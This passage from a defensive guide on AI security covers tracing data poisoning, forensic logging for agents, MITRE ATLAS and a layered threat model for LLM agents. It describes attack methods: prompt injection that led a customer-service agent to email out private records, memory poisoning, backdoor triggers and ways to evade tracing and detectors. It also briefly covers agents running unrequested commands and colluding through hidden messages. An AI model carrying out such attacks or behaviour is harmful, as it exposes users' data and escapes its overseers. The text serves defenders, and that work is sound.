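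These results assume that the defender still has the full training set, the model and the exact input, and that the attacker changed only data. An implant edited directly into the weights, like Lazarus, is out of scope. The researchers also warn of "false flag" attacks, in which someone crafts an error so that the search wrongly identifies an innocent supplier as the source. They did not test any. They advise that a person confirm the finding before anyone acts on it, and that organisations keep reliable records of where their data came from.

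Researchers disagree about how well the method withstands a determined attacker. In Shan and colleagues' detailed results for attackers trying to evade the search, precision fell at most from 99.8% to 94.1%, and at that point the attack worked only 21% of the time. But in *UTrace*, Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) designed poisoning attacks that evade methods based on unlearning. An attacker can exploit the difference between approximate unlearning and real retraining. Methods that remove one data owner's contribution at a time are also weak when two owners supply the same poison, because the attack survives the removal of either, so both look innocent.

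Rose and colleagues instead build on a measure of how far each training example pushed the model towards the observed error. In its original form the score is

s(z, z_a) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓ(θₜ, z) · ∇ℓ(θₜ, z_a)

where z is a training example, z_a is the misclassified input with the attacker's label, θₜ is the model at saved checkpoint t, and ηₜ is a weight. A high score means that learning z also taught the model the error. UTrace combines the scores of each owner's most relevant examples and ranks the owners. The researchers tested it against ten attacks on four datasets. Because owners may have deleted their data by the time of an incident, UTrace can store compressed gradients during training, but the defender has to arrange this in advance. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, developed a similar kind of tool to identify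 malicious participants in federated learning.

Finding most of the poison may not be enough to repair the model. In one experiment by Shan and colleagues, a tenth of 1.28 million images were poisoned and the method found 99.1% of the poisoned images, which would leave more than 1,000 in the training set. Schoepf (2024) warns in *Potion* that even full retraining can restore the backdoor if some poison remains. A defender who retrains after a search should therefore try the original malicious input on the new model before trusting it.

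Tracing is less reliable for large language models. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied models that became broadly harmful after further training on insecure code. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by comparing their gradients with those of the models' harmful answers. A random insecure example outranked a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance. The method can process about 939,000 examples in an hour on eight high-end processors and give an investigator a list of examples to check first, but a result as weak as Qwen's would be a poor basis for accusing a data supplier.

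Researchers usually have to plant bad training examples themselves to measure how accurately a method finds them. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains that real training corpora come with no record of which examples caused a behaviour, so its experiments insert known bad examples and check whether a method ranks them near the top, though poisoned examples from a real attack may be harder to find.

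### What to keep when the system is a language model

Tracing also fails if nobody kept the necessary records. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) points out that earlier methods do not work on code-completion models, because developers do not retain the gradients and there are no retrieved documents to examine. When a model does read outside text, *AttnTrace* (2025) offers a way to find the passage that led to a malicious output, if the investigator still has the text.

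When an agent runs a command nobody asked for, an investigator who has the complete input can run it again, several times because outputs vary, and then remove one passage at a time. If the command disappears when a particular document is removed, the cause may be prompt injection or a backdoor whose trigger happens to be in that document. Giving the same input to an unrelated model can help distinguish the two, since an injected instruction might well work on that model too, but a harmless-looking trigger should have no effect.

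An agent's own explanation of what happened is weak evidence. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) considers an automated bank transfer. An investigator can establish from the tool log which account number the agent submitted and what result came back. The agent's explanation shows only what the agent wrote. If it states that the user supplied the account number, the investigator still has to look for the number in the user's messages, because it may have come from an email. The investigator can establish which record the agent cited only if the log also contains an identifier that connects the citation to that record.

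Together these methods imply a list of records worth keeping.

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model version and a cryptographic hash of the weights | Whether someone changed the weights after release |
| The complete prompt, in the order the model received it | Whether an instruction came from the developer, the user or outside text |
| Full text of retrieved documents, with source and time | Which passage was responsible, even if the attacker has since changed the page |
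| Memory entries written and read, with the session of origin | Whether the attack began in an earlier session |
| Tool calls, with arguments, results and the account used | What the agent did and which systems it reached |
| Sources of training data, and saved checkpoints or compressed gradients | Which supplier's data may have caused the failure |

Investigators can also compare such records with incidents at other organisations. In ordinary security work, threat intelligence is shared information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave, which are called indicators of compromise. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) propose extending these indicators to suspicious model weights, unusual patterns in datasets and modified training scripts. Investigators have already published some indicators for AI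 systems, such as the hashes of malicious model files found on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and a network address associated with those files.

An attacker can defeat an exact hash by changing one byte of a file. Krawczyk and colleagues therefore recommend similarity hashes, which give similar files similar codes. A defender can then count the positions at which two codes differ and investigate when the number is small. Most of these techniques come from malware analysis, and adapting them to models and datasets is still largely a research task.

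The shared databases are better at recording that something happened than how it happened. The AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that most reports lack optional fields such as the attacker's intent and the type of failure. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, listed 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports. A team can use these sources to recognise a known malicious file, but finding no match is little reassurance.

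### Acting on an uncertain diagnosis

Even with good records, a defender may have to choose before the cause is certain. Suppose the evidence points to either attack X or attack Y, and the defender can deploy only one defence for now. Defence A stops 90% of X and none of Y. Defence B stops 60% of both. If p is the probability that the attack is X, defence A stops a share 0.9p of attempts on average and defence B stops 0.6. A is better only if

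0.9p > 0.6, or p > 2/3

The most specific defence against the most probable attack is often the wrong choice. For example, a defender who thinks X is 60% likely should still choose B, because A would stop only 54% of attempts on average.

The threshold also depends on how much damage each attack does. If a successful Y does h times as much damage as a successful X, A is better only when p/(1 − p) > 2h. The threshold for p is still two thirds when the damage is equal, and rises to 80% when Y is twice as damaging.

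The accuracy of a diagnostic tool is not the same thing as p. Suppose a tool reports X and is right 85% of the time whichever attack occurred, roughly the accuracy of the JPEG fingerprints. If the defender believed beforehand that X had probability q, the probability after the report is

p = 0.85q / (0.85q + 0.15(1 − q))

If q is 50%, p is 85% and A is the better choice. If q is 20%, p is only about 59%, so B remains better despite the report. The report justifies A only if q was above about 26%. If the tool's accuracy fell to 72%, as it did when the fingerprint experiment included more similar attacks, q would have to be above about 44%. A tool with a closed list also leaves out the chance that the attack is neither X nor Y, so its verdict looks more certain than it is.

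The defender can estimate the value of further investigation in the same way. At p = 50%, B stops 60% of attempts. A defender who learned the true cause first would use A against X and B against Y, and would stop 75% on average. But if a fifth of the attempts came during the investigation, while the system had no protection, the defender would stop 75% of the remaining four fifths, which is 60% of the total and no more than B alone. It is usually better to copy any evidence B might overwrite, deploy B immediately, and switch to A if the investigation raises p above two thirds.

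## The published roadmaps, what they link and what they leave out

A defender who has described an attack, and has some idea how likely each diagnosis is, can look the attack up in a published roadmap instead of starting from the research literature. MITRE ATLAS is usually the best place to begin because it gives attacks names that other security teams will recognise, and MITRE now updates it every month. But its links to defences are short and general, so most teams will want a second source that also describes what each defence does not protect against.

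### How ATLAS is organised

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how attackers behave in ordinary computer networks. ATLAS has four main kinds of entry. A tactic is an attacker's immediate aim, such as stealing credentials. A technique is a way of achieving that aim, and many have narrower sub-techniques. A mitigation is a measure that may counter one or more techniques. A case study describes a real incident or a security exercise and connects it to the techniques involved.

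The July 2026 data file of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two are specific to machine learning. "AI Model Access" covers every way of reaching a model, from using a product that contains it to knowing its internals in full. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparing an attack, such as by training a substitute model or crafting altered inputs. MITRE warns that some of this preparation is difficult to mitigate because attackers can do it offline.

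The 14 shared tactics matter because an attack on an AI system often continues outside the model. The later steps of the attack on Cline, for example, fit under "Lateral Movement" and "Credential Access" in ATLAS. MITRE added Lateral Movement only in October 2025, two months before Cline set up its agent. According to the entry, attackers may target training pipelines, and AI agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts.

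ATLAS has grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in its September 2025 changelog. LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS* lists 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques for version 5.4.0. The training organisation EC-Council put the total at 170 in August 2026, apparently counting techniques and sub-techniques together.

| Release | Techniques and sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
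|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 112 | 26 | 33 |
| Version 5.4.0 | 140 | 32 | 42 |
| August 2026 | 170 | 35 | 57 |

In eleven months the number of attack entries rose by about 52% and the number of mitigations by about 35%. Attacks aren't necessarily going without defences, because one mitigation can serve many techniques. But 35 mitigations have to cover 170 attack entries, and mitigations that broad tend to be vague.

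ATLAS stores mitigations and techniques as separate records, joined by a relation called "mitigates". This is the simplest form of the set of pairs R ⊆ A × D. In a 2024 copy of the mitigations kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, one mitigation is to limit what an organisation publishes about its machine-learning systems, and its link to an attack technique is tagged "almost-certain". The tag is very unlikely to be an estimate of the chance that the measure works, since a determined attacker has other ways to learn about a system. A team that imports ATLAS data into its own tools should not treat such a tag as a success rate.

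Anyone can download the whole knowledge base. A copy of MITRE's documentation, Ecosyste.ms' *mitre-atlas/atlas-data*, explains that a single file contains the tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies, and gives short programs for reading it. A knowledge graph now also lets users explore and query the connections between entries. MITRE has published the code for an AI agent that answers questions about ATLAS from this graph. The agent makes links quicker to find, but any that MITRE has not recorded will still be missing.

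The monthly releases are new; MITRE lists only three updates in all of 2024. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes the move to a monthly schedule and a first "rapid response report" on an emerging incident. MITRE has also investigated OpenClaw, the agent installed by Cline's attacker. Frequent releases make ATLAS harder to build on, because entries change. In September 2025, for example, "LLM Plugin Compromise" became "AI Agent Tool Invocation". A team should therefore record each technique's identifier and the ATLAS version it used, and check its roadmap against new releases.

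### From prompt injection to its mitigations

Prompt injection is technique AML.T0051 in ATLAS, under the tactic "Execution". A third-party copy of the entry, PromptRiskDB's *LLM Prompt Injection*, gives a total of six linked mitigations and lists four of them, each with a one-sentence reason.

| Mitigation | Reason for the link |
|---|---|
| Generative AI Guardrails (AML.M0020) | Can block harmful inputs that lead to prompt injection |
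| Generative AI Guidelines (AML.M0021) | Can instruct the model to refuse unsafe inputs |
| Generative AI Model Alignment (AML.M0022) | Can train the model away from unsafe prompts and responses |
| AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024) | Can help identify unsafe prompts after someone submits them |

These reasons are plausible, but they omit the conditions under which the defence works. For example, a guardrail that looks for explicit commands would probably miss the WiFi document. The entry also gives no failure rate, cost or account of what the attacker can still do, so a defender can use it only as a list of things to consider.

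The entry's case study shows what the four mitigations leave out. In June 2025 researchers at Zenity, a security company, attacked a customer service agent they had built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, modelled on one used by the consultancy McKinsey. The agent read customers' emails, looked up their history and forwarded each request to a suitable consultant. The researchers first found an inbox that an AI agent managed, then sent prompts that made the agent reveal its tools and knowledge sources, and finally sent one that made it retrieve private customer records and email them out. Microsoft fixed the problem and Zenity's prompts no longer work, but others may, according to PromptRiskDB.

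Three of the four mitigations are meant to stop the model from following the attacker's instructions, and the fourth keeps a record. None limits what happens if the model follows them anyway. This agent only needed to email consultants, so a rule against messaging anyone else would have blocked the last step, however the attacker worded the prompt. A defender looking for such measures has to turn to the technique for the later step, "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation". The defender should therefore follow the links from every step in the path, not only from the technique that gives the attack its name.

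### What the maturity levels measure

Since September 2025 each technique has had a maturity level, which grades the evidence that attackers can use it. MITRE defines three:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Feasible | Someone has shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting |
| Demonstrated | Someone has shown it to be effective in a red-team exercise, or on a realistic AI-enabled system |
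| Realized | A threat actor has used it in a real incident |

MITRE's website now has a filter for these levels, and Cunningham and Dotter present the filter as a way to set priorities between emerging and mature threats. It is more useful for sorting entries than for removing them. A team that looked only at Realized techniques could miss weight implants like Lazarus, which Microsoft has not seen real attackers use, and that would be a serious omission for a company that downloads models from strangers.

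A technique and its sub-techniques can also have different levels. In the July 2026 data, "Acquire Public AI Artifacts" is Realized, but its sub-technique for datasets is only Demonstrated. A single level can cover very different versions of an attack. The phishing pages in NIST's example are evidence only of evasion by crude alterations.

Most importantly, the level applies only to the attack. A defender can tell from prompt injection's Realized level that the threat is real, but not whether guardrails stop it.

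### How ATLAS has answered its critics

A laboratory demonstration is enough for ATLAS's Feasible level, so it is partly unfair to criticise ATLAS, as many do, for waiting for documented attacks and lagging behind what attackers could do. But somebody still has to demonstrate each attack and submit it. The monthly schedule and a simpler process for outside contributions should shorten the delay. According to Cunningham and Dotter, the latest phase of their collaboration with industry added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than ten mitigations and more than 20 case studies. The 16 organisations they thank are mostly banks, security firms and large technology companies, so attacks that mainly affect others, such as small software projects, may take longer to appear.

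ATLAS's coverage of agents has improved most. In September 2025 MITRE and Zenity added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, including "AI Agent Context Poisoning", which has one sub-technique for an agent's memory and another for a single conversation thread. ATLAS now has an entry that fits the WiFi document. The defender has to clean up after the session ends only if the agent's memory was poisoned.

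The other complaint, that the mitigations are too general to implement, is still fair. "Generative AI Guidelines" advises developers to instruct the model but doesn't supply instructions that work. *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (Wilson, 2025) suggests a practical response, testing the guidelines automatically against prompt injection while building the system. MITRE has also begun to help with testing. Cunningham and Dotter report work on playbooks for imitating attacks, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and plan to release the code. That would let a team test its own version of a mitigation, but the team would still have to write that version. It couldn't get help from D3FEND, MITRE's separate knowledge graph of defences, because the *LLM Prompt Injection* entry there has no artifacts from which to infer a link to defences.

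### Using language models to find missing threats

In December 2025, researchers tried another way to fill the gaps in ATLAS. They used language models to extract missing threats from the literature, which is too large for any team of editors to read in full.

Such a system produces a list of candidate threats. If a model extracts a threat from a paper and a person can find the passage, that is evidence that the paper describes the threat, but much weaker evidence that the threat belongs in a roadmap. The paper may have tested the attack under conditions that no real system meets, as with the memory attack that needed an agent to store the same text hundreds of times. The threat may also be an old one under a new name. Researchers often coin names, and ATLAS renames its own entries, so simply comparing names will overstate how much is missing.

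It is better to have a person who knows the field check a random sample of the extracted threats against their sources than to run the model again. A model that confuses jailbreaks with prompt injection is likely to do so every time, so its answers will agree but be wrong. The same person should also read some papers independently and note what the model missed, since checking the extracted list can only find false entries.

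Extracted links between attacks and defences need even more caution. Papers usually report that a defence worked against particular attacks in particular settings, and a short phrase such as "defence A mitigates attack B" leaves out those limits. For now, it seems reasonable to let a model suggest rows for a roadmap but require a person to read the source before adding a link.

### A map by component and delay

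*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) differs from ATLAS by examining which part of an agent an attack exploits and how long the attack takes to cause harm. Chu argues that names like "prompt injection" are a poor guide to where a defence should go, because attacks with the same name can require defences in different places.

Two incidents illustrate the argument. In one, a malicious tool server for the email service Postmark secretly copied an agent's outgoing messages to the attacker. In the other, text in a project's files caused the coding assistant GitHub Copilot to run commands. Chu puts both under "Insecure Plugin Design", a category in a list of risks published by OWASP, a security non-profit. A defender going by that label would audit software packages and check their signatures. Chu instead recommends verifying the tool server's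 description against a known hash in the first case, and isolating tools and marking file contents as untrusted in the second. The argument is persuasive, but the OWASP category was Chu's own choice, taken from the 2023 version of the list.

The resulting Layered Attack Surface Model divides an agent system into seven layers. It then sorts attacks into four classes by the delay between planting the attack and the harm:

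- T1, where the harm comes within one call to the model
- T2, where it comes later in the same session
- T3, where the attack passes through stored memory into a later session
- T4, where it does not depend on sessions at all

These are close to the four values for persistence in an attack description. The main difference is that T4 includes gradual drift in an agent's behaviour as well as dormant backdoors in the weights. Chu searched four databases for work from January 2021 to April 2026, found 1,634 records, and kept 116 papers after removing duplicates and screening. Some papers were assigned to more than one cell of the grid, so there are 144 assignments in total.

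In the table below, the first number in each cell is how many papers Chu assigned to that cell. The second is how many of Chu's 15 classes of defence are claimed to cover it.

| Layer | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation (the trained model) | 13 / 3 | 9 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 6 / 0 |
| 2. Cognitive (plans and reasoning) | 9 / 1 | 7 / 1 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| 3. Memory | 8 / 2 | 9 / 2 | 6 / 3 | 2 / 1 |
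| 4. Tool execution | 13 / 4 | 8 / 3 | 3 / 1 | 3 / 0 |
| 5. Coordination (messages between agents) | 7 / 1 | 4 / 2 | 3 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 6. Ecosystem (installed tools, packages and models) | 8 / 3 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 7. Governance (logs and accountability) | 5 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 3 | 3 / 2 |

Seven of the 28 cells have no defence. Chu states that three of the seven contain documented attacks, but the paper's own counts show 24 assignments of research papers to six of them. Three looks too low, even though some of those papers may not study attacks. For instance, the six papers in the cell for dormant attacks on the trained model include BackdoorLLM, a benchmark that covers eight backdoor strategies.

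The grid also shows little research on slow attacks against the upper layers. The six cells for T3 and T4 in layers 5 to 7 make up 21% of the grid but have only nine assignments, or 6.3% of the total. Chu adds that these cells contain the most severe threats. The evidence for that is weaker, because Chu doesn't measure severity on any scale and relies mainly on how long such attacks would take to detect.

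### How far to trust the grid

A single author made all the assignments, and nobody else independently coded the papers to check for agreement. Chu tested the 6.3% figure by dropping papers and changing assignments at random, and it stayed between roughly 5% and 8%. Those tests can rule out dependence on a few papers, but they cannot detect a rule that the author applied wrongly throughout.

Chu describes the defence counts as an upper bound. They record what each type of defence is supposed to cover, and Chu did not measure whether the defences work. For example, interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, count towards all four time classes in layers 2 and 7, but Chu concedes that in practice their coverage is closer to T1 alone. If so, the cell for attacks on an agent's reasoning within a session is also empty, which brings the number of empty cells to eight. Human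 review is the only defence against delayed attacks through tools, and its quality falls as the number of decisions grows.

The T4 column has a similar problem. It combines drift and dormant backdoors, so a cell can appear covered when the defence addresses only one of them. Long-term monitoring may detect drift, because the agent's behaviour changes gradually, but, as Chu acknowledges, it will not detect a backdoor that has never been triggered.

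A defender may have options even where a cell is empty. For example, comparing stored weights with a trusted original is a strong defence against an implant like Lazarus, but the grid lists no defence against dormant attacks on the trained model. Chu's search also left out most conference talks, vendors' advisories and red-team reports, where practical defences often appear first. ATLAS draws on incidents and exercises, so each source covers some of what the other omits.

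Chu also found that none of ten benchmarks for agent security tested T3 or T4 attacks, which would make it impossible to measure progress against them. That finding is already out of date for attacks through memory, because MemoryDojo and the experiments by Dash and colleagues both follow an attack from one session into a later one.

The survey offers a formal argument for placing defences at every layer. Suppose a defence d reads only material at one layer, and an attack a changes only material at another. Then

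Pr(d raises an alert | a) = Pr(d raises an alert | no attack)

The defence behaves the same way whether or not the attack is present, so it cannot help detect the attack. The proof takes two lines because the assumptions almost contain the conclusion, but many real attacks do not satisfy those assumptions. The WiFi document reached the agent's memory through a file that the agent opened with a tool, so a detector that reads tool outputs had a chance to catch it. PromptArmor did catch a minority of such attacks. Chu accepts that the theorem does not cover attacks that cross layers, and observes that dangerous attacks frequently do. A defender can still take a useful check from it: for each step of an attack, does any defence read the material the attacker changed?

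### Seven recipes and their residual risks

The most practical part of the survey is its seven "recipes". Each lists defences to use together against one class of attack, and names the risks that would remain. ATLAS's entry for prompt injection has nothing comparable.

| Attack | Defences to use together | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Separate channels for instructions and data; a filter on tool outputs; a sandbox; approval for irreversible actions | Optimised text that looks ordinary to the filter; instructions saved to memory |
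| Memory poisoning across sessions | Access controls on memory; agreement between several sources; a record of origin; retrieval that favours trusted entries | Several sources agreeing on a false entry; gradual drift |
| Compromised tool server | Hash checks on components; signed descriptions; a sandbox for each server; a log of tool calls | A compromised vendor with a valid signature; descriptions that change during use |
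| Jailbreak that spreads between agents | Signed messages; agents built on different models; monitoring for correlated behaviour; isolated channels | Hidden collusion; spread through shared memory |
| Dormant backdoor | Checkpoints of verified origin; audits of fine-tuning; inspection of the weights; long-term monitoring | Triggers that no test includes; changes too subtle for inspection to find |
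| Collusion through hidden messages | Statistical audits; rigidly structured messages; agents built on different models | New ways of encoding messages |
| Misaligned agent with no outside attacker | A log of actions; a baseline of normal behaviour; drift detection; review of irreversible actions | Dormant backdoors; slow detection, because monitoring needs many sessions |

The third column can change a team's decision. For example, according to the recipe, a signature on a tool server's description only shows who published it. If an attacker has taken over the publisher, the signature will still be valid, so a team that chooses signed descriptions to secure its supply chain also needs the sandbox and the log.

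Chu presents each recipe as the minimum needed against an attacker who knows about the defences. No experiment in the survey tests a complete recipe, so this is a judgement based on studies of the separate parts. The recipes repeatedly call for auditing memory across sessions, labelling tool outputs by how far the agent should trust them, and keeping detailed logs of actions, but Chu says published work does not yet provide these in usable form. The hash checks for tool servers rely on an "agent bill of materials", Chu's proposed list of everything that affects an agent's behaviour, which is not an established standard.

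The evidence for individual parts of a recipe can also be hard to trace. The recipe for memory poisoning includes A-MemGuard, a method that requires several sources to agree before an agent updates its memory. According to the survey, A-MemGuard stops over 95% of attacks and reduces throughput by about 15%, but the reference for these figures is another survey. Elsewhere, the text attributes a legal analysis to Mökander and colleagues, but the entry in the reference list is for a work by Boddy and Joseph. Errors like these don't make the recipes wrong, but a defender should find the original experiment before relying on a number.

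The recipe for indirect prompt injection includes a sandbox, but in Cline's case this would have stopped the attack only if it also separated the agent from the shared cache. The recipe doesn't mention caches or long-lived publishing tokens. ATLAS is better for describing attacks that move from an agent into ordinary infrastructure.

### Choosing where to start

Three other roadmaps suit more particular needs. SAFE-AI, also from MITRE, maps the threats in ATLAS to controls in NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security and privacy measures that US federal agencies use. Many organisations already have someone responsible for each of those controls, so the mapping helps them assign an unfamiliar threat to an existing team. The OWASP AI Exchange is an open document that volunteers revise continuously. It groups threats by whether they arise during development, through use of the model, or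 from conventional attacks on the running system, and describes controls for them. MITRE's Odyssey paper starts with the consequence, then covers attacks that could cause it, then mitigations. Evidence often arrives in this order, since a team may know that a model has leaked data long before it knows how.

| Roadmap | Unit of attack | Unit of defence | A good place to start when |
|---|---|---|---|
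| ATLAS | Technique or sub-technique | Mitigation | The team has traces of an attack and needs to identify its steps |
| Layered model | Class of attack, by component and delay | Set of controls used together | The system is an agent and the team knows which component the attack reached |
| SAFE-AI | ATLAS threat | Control in NIST SP 800-53 | The organisation already manages its security through those controls |
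| OWASP AI Exchange | Threat, by how it reaches the system | Control | Developers are reviewing threats before release |
| Odyssey | Attack, reached from its consequence | Mitigation | The team knows only what harm occurred |

A team can combine them, and for the WiFi document it probably should. ATLAS supplies the name, "AI Agent Context Poisoning", with the sub-technique for memory. The layered model puts the attack at layer 3, in class T3, which leads to the recipe for memory poisoning. The recipe includes a warning that agreement between sources fails as a check if several of them repeat the same false statement. The team then has to ask how many independent documents describe its WiFi procedure. If there is only one, a strict rule requiring agreement would keep the attacker's statement out of memory, along with every true statement that appears in a single document. Whether that loss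 is acceptable depends on what the agent needs to remember, so the team can't decide it from ATLAS or the recipe alone.

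## Deriving the links from an attack to its candidate defences

A team that cannot find a usable link in a published roadmap has to derive one itself. It can do this in five steps:

1. List the conditions that must all hold for the attack to succeed.
2. For each condition, look for a defence that would make it false.
3. Strike out any defence that needs access the defender lacks, such as the training data, the weights, the inputs or, for an agent, control over its permissions.
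4. Label each remaining link by what the defence does: prevent, detect, contain or recover.
5. Record what the defence assumes about the attack, and the residual risk.

The first two steps rest on simple logic. If an attack a needs conditions C₁ to Cₙ, then

a succeeds ⇒ C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ

so making any one of them false stops the attack. The derivation can still go wrong in two ways. A listed condition may not be necessary, because the attacker has another route. Or the defence may remove the condition only for some versions of the attack. The second mistake is easy to miss, because a defence often relies on a feature that most known attacks share but that no attacker actually needs.

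The labels in step 4 describe how a defence helps. A preventive defence stops an attempted attack from working, and a detecting defence reveals the attack. Containment limits the harm while the cause remains, and recovery removes the cause.

### A backdoored classifier from a third party

Suppose a company that builds delivery robots downloads a classifier for road signs. Whoever trained it planted a backdoor that makes it classify a stop sign with a small yellow square on it as a speed limit sign. Without the square, the model is accurate. The company has the weights, some trusted road-sign photographs of its own, and control over what the robot does with each image, but it has never seen the training data.

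The survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) compares a backdoor attack to opening a lock with a key. The model must contain a hidden backdoor, the input must contain a trigger, and the two must match. Each condition gives a family of defences: removing the backdoor, removing the trigger, or breaking the match between them.

Changing every image slightly before the classifier receives it is the least computationally demanding way to break the match between the trigger and the backdoor. The robot's software shrinks or flips each photograph, and the classifier labels the result. An ordinary sign is still recognisable, but the trigger may no longer have the appearance or position that the backdoor responds to. Li and colleagues report that such changes can sharply reduce an attack's success while adding almost no computation.

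Flipping is unsuitable for road signs because it turns a left-turn arrow into a right-turn arrow. Shrinking is also doubtful. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that physical triggers are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. An attacker whose yellow square has to work on a street must already have trained the backdoor to tolerate different distances and angles, so it would probably tolerate a little shrinking too. The link is more promising when attackers upload image files and can place the trigger exactly.

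The company could try fine-pruning to remove the backdoor itself. The neurons responsible for a backdoor are usually inactive when the model processes ordinary images, so the company runs trusted images through the model and deletes the neurons or filters that stay inactive. Further training on trusted images then restores some of the lost accuracy.

How much a defender can prune varies greatly. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested fine-pruning on a ten-class task, using 10,000 trusted images and removing 20% of the channels in one layer. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) worked with 1,000 classes and had to stop at a pruning rate of 0.1%, because higher rates reduced the model's accuracy by more than two percentage points.

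A method called STRIP looks for the trigger in each incoming image. The defender blends the image with N different trusted images, classifies every blend, and computes the average entropy, a measure of how undecided the model is:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ pₙᵢ log pₙᵢ

Here pₙᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i for blend n. Blending an ordinary stop sign with other pictures makes the model's predictions uncertain, so H is high. If the yellow square is present and survives the blending, the model still gives "speed limit" a high probability, and H is low. The robot can discard any image whose H falls below a threshold set on trusted images. This takes N extra classifications per image, which may be too slow for a moving robot. STRIP also depends on one trigger working on any image, so an attacker who generates a different trigger for each image can evade it.

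### What the buyer can run

Li and colleagues divide practical backdoor defences into seven groups. The table applies step 3 to these groups for a buyer who has the weights and for one who can only send images to the seller's online service.

| Group of defences | Condition removed | Buyer with the weights | Buyer with only an online service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter inputs before classification | Match | Yes | Yes |
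| Rebuild the model, for example by fine-pruning | Backdoor | Yes | No |
| Reconstruct the trigger, then repair the model | Backdoor | Yes | Some versions find triggers, but the buyer cannot repair the model |
| Diagnose the model and reject it if infected | Backdoor | Yes | Some versions |
| Limit the influence of poison during training | Backdoor | **Struck out:** no control of training | **Struck out** |
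| Filter the training data | Backdoor | **Struck out:** no training data | **Struck out** |
| Filter inputs, for example with STRIP | Trigger | Yes | Yes |

The company therefore cannot use methods that screen training examples, such as activation clustering and spectral signatures. Asking the seller for the data would not fully solve this. As Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) point out in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a buyer who outsources training never learns which dataset the trainer used, so a dishonest seller could supply a clean one.

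Access to a defence can also depend on how much data the defender has. Any buyer with the weights can fine-tune the model on trusted images, but Schneider and colleagues needed about 40% of the clean training set, or 512,466 images, to remove one of their backdoors completely. Few buyers could check that many by hand. A roadmap that records only "needs clean data" would greatly overstate how many buyers can use this defence.

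The three conditions also leave out the robot's response. They explain only how the classifier comes to give a wrong answer, which does no harm until the robot acts on it. Adding the robot's action as a fourth condition suggests a different kind of defence, in which the robot could slow down at every junction on its map, whatever the classifier reports. The company's roadmap might then contain these rows.

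| Defence | Label | Assumption | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink each image | Prevent | The backdoor responds only to a trigger of a particular size or position | Triggers built to tolerate such changes; the backdoor stays in the model |
| Fine-pruning | Recover | The backdoor uses neurons that ordinary images leave inactive | Backdoors that share neurons with normal recognition |
| STRIP | Detect | One trigger works on any image and survives blending | Triggers tailored to each image; false alarms; delay |
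| Slow down at mapped junctions | Contain | The map is correct and the attacker cannot change it | Temporary signs and junctions missing from the map |

The defence in the last row needs no access to the model and assumes nothing about the backdoor. As in Cline's case, a search of the literature on the attack would probably miss it.

### A worked mapping for poisoning

Cinà and colleagues did much of this work for poisoning attacks on image classifiers. They reviewed more than 100 papers and categorised about 45 attacks and over 70 defences. For each defence, they recorded whether the defender needs the training data, a separate clean dataset, control of the training procedure, or the model's parameters. They then matched types of attack with six classes of defence.

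Their matrix is more informative than a plain set of pairs R ⊆ A × D. A missing pair in R could mean that the defence cannot work or that nobody has tried it. Cinà and colleagues keep these apart, so their mapping is closer to a function

L : A × D → {tested, untested, impossible}

The "impossible" cells follow from the conditions of the attack. For example, reconstructing the trigger is impossible against targeted poisoning, because the attacker makes the model misclassify particular inputs without a trigger. Filtering inputs is impossible against indiscriminate poisoning, which lowers accuracy on everything, because the attacker does not alter the inputs.

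A team can also find possible new links in the "untested" cells. When Cinà and colleagues wrote, nobody had tested input filters against targeted poisoning. They argue that two kinds might still detect it: filters that compare several models' answers, and filters that check whether a prediction stays the same when the input changes slightly. Targeted poisoning makes the model behave implausibly around the chosen input, and both kinds of filter check for this. A team could reasonably add this link to its roadmap, marked as untested.

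Coverage is very uneven. Around fifty defences had been tested against patch triggers like the yellow square, but only eleven against semantic triggers, such as sunglasses on a face. Only about a sixth of the defences had been tested against more than one kind of trigger. Some of these gaps have probably closed since 2022. A "tested" cell shows only that someone ran the experiment, so a team still has to find out how well the defence worked.

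The survey links indiscriminate poisoning to a defence that would take the robot company very little effort, its ordinary accuracy test. A seller who used this attack would deliver a visibly inaccurate model, so the test should catch it. The test would not catch a backdoor or "sponge" poisoning. Sponge poisoning makes a model slower instead of less accurate, so the company should also time the model.

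### Linking through a shared object

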